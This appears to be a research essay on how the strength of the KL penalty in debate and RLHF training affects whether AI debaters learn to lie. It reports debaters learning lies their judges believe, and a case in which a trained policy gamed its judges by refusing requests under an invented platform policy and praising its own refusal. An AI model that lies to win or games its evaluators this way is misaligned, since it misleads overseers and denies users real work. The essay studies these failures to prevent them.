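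Such a penalty might be enough to keep Bob honest when Alice is right. Suppose the reference model, following the Honest Broker instructions, attacks a correct solution 10% of the time and otherwise confirms it. Kenton and colleagues found that Bob's quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's votes but rarely a majority, so suppose that attacking gains him 0.1 on average. At β = 0.1, the optimal Bob attacks 23% of correct solutions. At β = 0.02 he attacks 94% of them, and without a penalty he attacks them all. Because false attacks earn little, a moderate penalty could preserve much of the honesty that the instructions alone did not. The penalty would do much less to prevent an invented quotation that wins the whole debate, because the odds bound at β = 0.1 is loose.

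Developers can give the two roles different values of β even if one network plays both, because each answer comes from a known role. But training one role can affect the other. Kirchner and colleagues saw the helpful prover's accuracy fall towards the end of each round, and suggest this was because it shared weights with the sneaky prover. Separate networks would avoid the problem but double the memory needed for the model weights.

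The penalty's effect also depends on the reference model's instructions. Kirchner and colleagues' prompt for the sneaky prover announced a "dishonest mode" and asked for a subtle flaw. If they computed the penalty under the same prompt, as is usual, it pulled the sneaky prover towards a reference model that had also been told to deceive.

### An experiment to separate the penalty from the game

A direct test would vary the rules and β independently. Alice could train alone, with a frozen critic, or with a critic that trains alongside her, with each setup tested at five values of β, including zero. Her learning rate and number of training answers should be the same throughout. The researchers should also report her whole-answer divergence from the original model, to compare games at equal divergence as well as at equal β.

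The judge should have one known weakness that a critic can expose, such as a tendency to overlook an arithmetic error, and another that a critic can't, such as believing a false report of a computation that only Alice can run.

To tell lies from mistakes, the researchers could compare Alice's answers in the debates with her answers to neutral questions, as the MASK benchmark does. When she reports the result of a computation, they could compare her claim with the actual output. They should run the whole experiment twice, once with a reference model that rarely lies and once with one that lies often.

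With three repetitions of each condition, this comes to 90 runs. The concurrent Qwen study estimated about $250 for a run of 100 steps, so 90 runs at that scale would cost roughly $22,500.

If the penalty is the main cause of Alice's honesty, she should lie less as β rises in all three games, and adding a trained critic should make little difference at the same KL divergence. If the game is the main cause, she should rarely tell the lies that a critic can expose, even at β = 0, and when she starts from the dishonest reference model, she should become more honest under a weak penalty than under a strong one. The critic can't expose the false computations in any version, so whether Alice lies about those should depend almost entirely on β and on how often the reference model does.

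## Choosing the penalty strength without honesty labels

Developers use debate for questions where nobody can reliably recognize lies, so they can't choose β by trying several values and keeping the smallest one at which the trained debater tells an acceptable number of lies. If β is too small, the policy learns whatever lies the judge believes, and if β is too large, the policy stays close to the reference model and learns little. Developers can't tell from the reward curve which mistake they are making, because convincing lies and good arguments both raise the reward.

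### A worst-case rule

With scores between 0 and 1, the odds bound says that training multiplies the odds of a deceptive answer by at most e^(1/β). Let F be the largest increase in those odds that a developer will accept. Then e^(1/β) must be no larger than F, so

β ≥ 1 / ln F

If the reference model's odds of deception are 1 to 1,000 and the developer will accept 1 to 100, then F is 10 and β must be at least 1/ln 10, or about 0.43.

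This β also limits how much more likely good answers can become. If one answer scores 0.5 more than another, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's ratio of their probabilities by only e^(0.5/0.43), or about 3.2. If the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time and correct solutions score 0.5 more than wrong ones, the optimal policy solves it 44% of the time. A more honest reference model allows a smaller β and therefore more learning, as the table shows for the same limit of 1 to 100.

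| Reference model's odds of deception | Smallest safe β | Increase in odds of an answer that scores 0.5 more | Problems solved, up from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.43 | 3.2 times | 44% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 0.22 | 10 times | 71% |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 100 times | 96% |

Developers could relax the rule if they knew that no lie scores more than Δ above an honest answer. They would then need only β ≥ Δ/ln F. With Δ = 0.3 and F = 10, a β of 0.13 is enough, and the answer that scores 0.5 more becomes 46 times as likely. How much a policy can safely learn therefore depends on how large the judge's reward for good answers is relative to its largest reward for lying, which developers can change by improving the judge but not by adjusting β. Δ is hard to establish because a search for persuasive lies may miss the highest-scoring one.

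The rule still requires developers to measure how often the reference model lies. That is hard, but they have to do it only once, on a frozen model, rather than for every policy they train.

### Controllers and budgets

The simplest method is to choose a β and leave it alone. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and had a controller adjust β after each update:

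e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy has reached 11, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. At 15 nats the limit applies and β rises by 2%, the most it can change in one update, so doubling β takes at least 35 updates.

Because a controller lowers β whenever the divergence is below the target, it can allow lies that a fixed β would prevent. Developers could avoid this by using the worst-case rule to set a minimum β. Controllers can also react too strongly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) tested an adaptive controller with an initial β of 0.05. Partway through training, the reward began to fall because the policy had moved so far from the reference model that the penalty outweighed the reward.

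A hard budget sets a maximum divergence and rejects anything above it. Cohen and colleagues built this kind of limit into their policy. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used a cruder version, discarding every run that ended with a divergence above 20 because those runs tended to produce repetitive text that exploited the reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a budget from the amount of preference data. Suppose the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the quality of the rest. The best a policy can do is pick the best of roughly 2pM relevant answers, and picking the best of n takes about ln n nats.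 With a budget of K nats, the gain in quality is therefore at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Raising the budget beyond about ln(pM) nats brings no further benefit and risks over-optimization. If p is 1%, the second term is 4.1 nats for 3,000 comparisons and 8.7 nats for 300,000, so a hundred times more data justifies only 4.6 more nats.

In experiments that treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as true quality, the best achievable gain grew with M much as the formula predicts. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted sampled answers rather than training a policy, and p is a simplified quantity that developers would have to guess. Like the guarantee for χPO, the theory assumes that labelers don't consistently prefer some kind of lie. If they do, more comparisons would still justify a larger budget, which the policy could use to tell that kind of lie.

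### Changing β after training

Trying many values of β normally means training many models. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, avoid this by mixing the trained model with its reference as they write. The optimal policy for β multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant. Raising that factor to the power λ gives exp(λr/β), which is the factor for a penalty strength of β/λ. The optimal policy for β/λ is therefore proportional to

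π_ref(y) · (π(y)/π_ref(y))^λ

A λ of 0 gives the reference model, a λ of 1 gives the trained model, and values above 1 simulate a weaker penalty than the one used in training. In practice, the method mixes the two models' scores for each next token, which only approximates the formula for whole texts.

Suppose training has raised the odds of a lie from 1:1,000 to 1:1. Setting λ = 1/2 lowers them to about 1:32, and λ = 1/3 lowers them to 1:100. The same rule also lowers the odds of good answers.

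Liu, Guo and colleagues trained a summarizer at β = 0.1 and used mixing to imitate values from 0.2 down to 0.01. The results generally matched those of models retrained at each value, and suggested that 0.1 was too strong a penalty. In another test, a model had to rewrite arguments for and against a policy without adding anything. It invented claims when λ was small, which kept it close to the reference, and invented fewer at λ = 2. At λ = 5 it copied the arguments and became incoherent. Staying closer to the reference made the model less faithful in this task, where the reward discouraged invention.

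Mixing doubles the time and memory needed to write an answer, and *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) looks for a way to get the same control from a single model. In debate, mixing gives Alice's best policy at the new β against the Bob she trained with, whereas retraining at the new β would also change Bob. Developers also still need a way to choose among the many values of β that mixing lets them try easily. The researchers chose by asking a large model, PaLM 2, which summaries it preferred, but a judge that prefers convincing lies would lead developers to choose a β that permits such lies.

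### When the nominal β is not the effective one

Training programs estimate KL divergence from the policy's samples, and a poor choice of estimator can change what the penalty does. Shah and colleagues studied two common estimators, K1 = −ln ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's. Both give the right divergence on average. But training follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the model most improve the objective. The gradient depends on whether the program subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

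| Estimator | Placement | Average effect | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | The intended penalty, KL(π‖π_ref) | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | None | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | A distorted penalty | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | A penalty on KL(π_ref‖π) at each token | Stable |

Putting the K1 estimate of the KL divergence directly in the loss has no effect on average. The gradient of ln π averages to zero over the policy's own samples because the probabilities always sum to 1. A developer who set β to 0.43 this way would add noise to training but no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

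GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss, which invalidates the worst-case rule. Suppose a single token decides between the truth, which scores 0, and a lie, which scores 1. If the reference model almost never lies, a policy that lies with probability p has a penalized reward of about p + β · ln(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1 − β. At β = 0.43, the optimal policy lies 57% of the time, however rare the lie was under the reference model, whereas the intended penalty would have kept lying to about 1%. The reference model's honesty doesn't affect this optimum because KL(π_ref‖π) averages over the reference model's outputs, which almost never include the lie. Training is still less likely to discover the lie if the reference model rarely tells it.

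GRPO also changes the effective β by dividing scores by their standard deviation among the answers to the same question. If that standard deviation is 0.1, a nominal β of 0.43 acts like 0.043, and the limit on the increase in odds rises from 10-fold to 10-billion-fold.

Shah and colleagues recommend K1 in the reward, which also improved accuracy. With Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, its accuracy was higher than that of K3 in the loss by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. Raising β lowered accuracy in both of these stable setups. The researchers tested values up to 1, so their results cover penalties as strong as the worst-case rule requires and suggest that such penalties hold back learning. None of the four combinations gives exactly the intended gradient when the policy trains on text from an older version of itself, as it often does in large training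 runs to save time.

### Over-optimization and early stopping

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy moves further from its starting point under an imperfect judge. A 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people. It labeled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a smaller model while tracking the larger model's score, which they called the gold score. It rose at first and then fell. In reinforcement learning it followed

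gold score = d · (a − b · ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the smaller reward model. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), so a developer who knew a and b could calculate where to stop. But estimating them takes gold scores, which are the labels that developers lack. A budget found with best-of-N sampling doesn't carry over either, because reinforcement learning used far more divergence for the same improvement.

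When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty acted much like stopping training early. At a given divergence, it raised the policy's score from the smaller reward model but did not measurably raise the gold score. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

The penalty and early stopping may still differ in their effect on honesty. Early stopping limits average divergence, which still allows rare lies, while a fixed β with the intended gradient limits the odds of every lie if training gets close to the optimum. An average gold score would barely reflect that difference. Gao and colleagues noted that a tiny, well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behavior within a small KL budget.

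Later studies have mostly confirmed the rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a judge that scored answers from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. The policy exploited the judge at every β they tried (0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). But even the largest penalty was weak. If scores for the same question had a standard deviation of one point, GRPO's normalization would make a β of 0.1 equivalent to about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1.

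Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, got their best creative writing with the smallest β they tried, 0.002. They found no divergence threshold that separated safe from unsafe training. Their gold judge was a model trained on readers' votes for stories, so the result concerns quality, not honesty. A developer who tuned β for quality this way would choose almost no penalty.

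Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that lowering β during training works better than keeping it fixed, but not as well as periodically updating the reference model. Their own method penalizes large gradients, which steers the policy towards answers whose reward doesn't change sharply when the policy changes slightly. In one run with a model as judge, the gradient grew just as the policy began to exploit the judge and the policy's true accuracy collapsed. A sudden rise in the gradient could therefore warn of exploitation without requiring labels. But they don't show that every exploit causes such a rise, and if a judge consistently scores a popular misconception as correct, the policy might learn to repeat it without one.

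### Questions with known answers

The most obvious substitute for honesty labels is to train on questions whose answers the developers know but the judge doesn't. The developers can measure how often the policy argues for something false at each β, then use the best β on questions nobody can check.

A β chosen on checkable questions transfers to uncheckable ones only if the judge is about equally easy to fool on both. Suppose the reference model lies once in 1,000 answers and the best lie on checkable questions scores 0.2 more than the truth. At β = 0.1, the policy lies in 0.7% of its answers, which may seem acceptable. If the best lie on uncheckable questions scores 0.8 more than the truth, the policy lies in 75% of its answers there at the same β. The reference model may also lie more on unfamiliar subjects. Testing on checkable questions also can't reveal lies that work only where nobody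 can check, such as a false report of an experiment that only the model ran.

Testing the judge on labeled examples before training isn't enough to choose β either, because accuracy on old answers is weak evidence of how well a judge will rate answers that a policy has optimized for high ratings. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories at every judge size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the direct judges reached higher peak ratings. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 rating points and then fell to 501, while the policy trained with the direct judge reached 961. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning itself may not explain the gap.

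Developers can make checkable questions more like uncheckable ones by withholding information from the judge, as Arnesen and colleagues did with stories that the judge couldn't read. Developers could also tune β on several subjects and use the largest value that any of them requires. This guards against ordinary variation between subjects, but not against a subject where the judge is much weaker.

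### A stronger judge on a sample

Developers could instead have a more capable judge review a sample of the policy's answers, since using that judge throughout training would be too expensive. This avoids the problem of transfer between subjects because the sample can come from the uncheckable questions. The review would still miss any lie that fools both judges.

Liu, Yu and colleagues trained the same Llama model with a small judge that reasoned before scoring, and checked the results with a much larger judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The larger judge's scores climbed, rising quickly after 700 to 1,000 steps, but the policy had learned to refuse requests. Asked for an essay about good habits, it cited an invented platform policy against writing essays, added a fake end-of-answer marker, and praised its own refusal. The larger judge accepted this, and rewriting its instructions to target the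 trick didn't help. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rated the policy's creative writing above that of Gemini 2.5.

A developer who chose β by the stronger judge's scores would have favored settings that allowed this behavior. The small judge had learned from the larger one's reasoning, which may explain why the same trick fooled both. When the researchers trained small judges without that reasoning, the policies fooled the small judges but not the larger one. A checking judge should therefore have as little in common with the training judge as possible. Liu, Yu and colleagues discovered the trick by reading outputs themselves and found it in all of more than 100 examples, but people would be much less likely to notice a subtle lie.

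One can also train a lie detector on a small number of expensive labels, as Cundy and Gleave did, but policies can learn to evade the detector.

### Disagreement among judges

If several judges score each answer, developers could raise β until the judges disagree about the policy's answers no more than they do about the reference model's. This method also works on questions whose answers can't be checked. It should catch lies that exploit a quirk of one judge, but it misses lies that all the judges believe. It would have missed the refusals in Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiment, since three different judges approved of them.

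Disagreement can also lower the reward directly. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the average score with

−c · ln( average of e^(−r/c) )

where c controls how much disagreement counts against an answer. If two judges both score an answer 0.6, the result is 0.6. If one gives 1 and the other 0.2, the average is the same, but with c = 0.5 the result is 0.45. The paper sets c equal to β for simplicity, while noting that the two do different jobs. For honesty it seems better to choose them separately, since c deals with lies that divide the judges and β also has to deal with lies that don't. Eisenstein and colleagues, whom Aouad and colleagues cite, found that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking without eliminating it.

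### Consistency checks

Developers could also apply the MASK benchmark's method to debates, and choose the smallest β at which the policy's answers in a debate still agree with its answers to neutral prompts. This works directly on uncheckable questions, but it misses lies that the policy tells in both settings, and debate training may change the neutral answers too. Comparing the debate answers with the reference model's neutral answers avoids that change, but then a policy that corrects the reference model's mistakes looks dishonest.

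The judge needs checking as well. Raychev and colleagues showed their judge each pair of stories in both orders and discarded the pair if the two verdicts contradicted each other. They had also tried to train their reasoning judges to be consistent by doubling the reward for correct verdicts when the majority verdict was right in both orders. This had almost no effect because the doubling applied to every correct verdict in a group, so GRPO's normalization cancelled it out.

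These substitutes miss different lies, so developers could use all of them and adopt the largest β that any of them gives. Even then, they could miss a falsehood that every judge believes and the policy tells consistently. The worst-case rule covers such falsehoods only if the estimate of the reference model's lie rate includes them.

### Current practice

Developers of reasoning models now use penalties far weaker than the worst-case rule requires, or no penalty at all. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert describes a shift from controllers to a small fixed β and then, in many cases, to no penalty.

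| Training | β |
|---|---|
| GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal | None |
| Policies of Liu, Yu and colleagues, by default | None |
| Reasoning judges of Raychev and colleagues | 0.00003 |
| Shah and colleagues' runs on text from older versions of the policy | 0.005 |
| Policies of Raychev and colleagues, by default | 0.02 |
| Open-instruct, a public training program | 0.05 |

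These numbers aren't strictly comparable because the runs scale rewards and estimate divergence differently.

The reasons for dropping the penalty have little to do with honesty. GLM-5's developers wanted faster improvement. The TMax team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. According to Lambert, the main problem for agents that use tools over many turns is a mismatch between the copy of the model that generates the text and the copy being updated. Developers now limit the divergence between those two copies. This keeps each update small, but over many updates the policy can still move as far from the original model as it could if the reference moved with it.

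Reinforcement learning has some tendency to stay near the original model even without a penalty. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning favors those with a small KL divergence from the starting model. This would help keep a debater honest if honest ways of winning were closer to the starting model than dishonest ones, but it would favor lying if the closest way to win were a lie.
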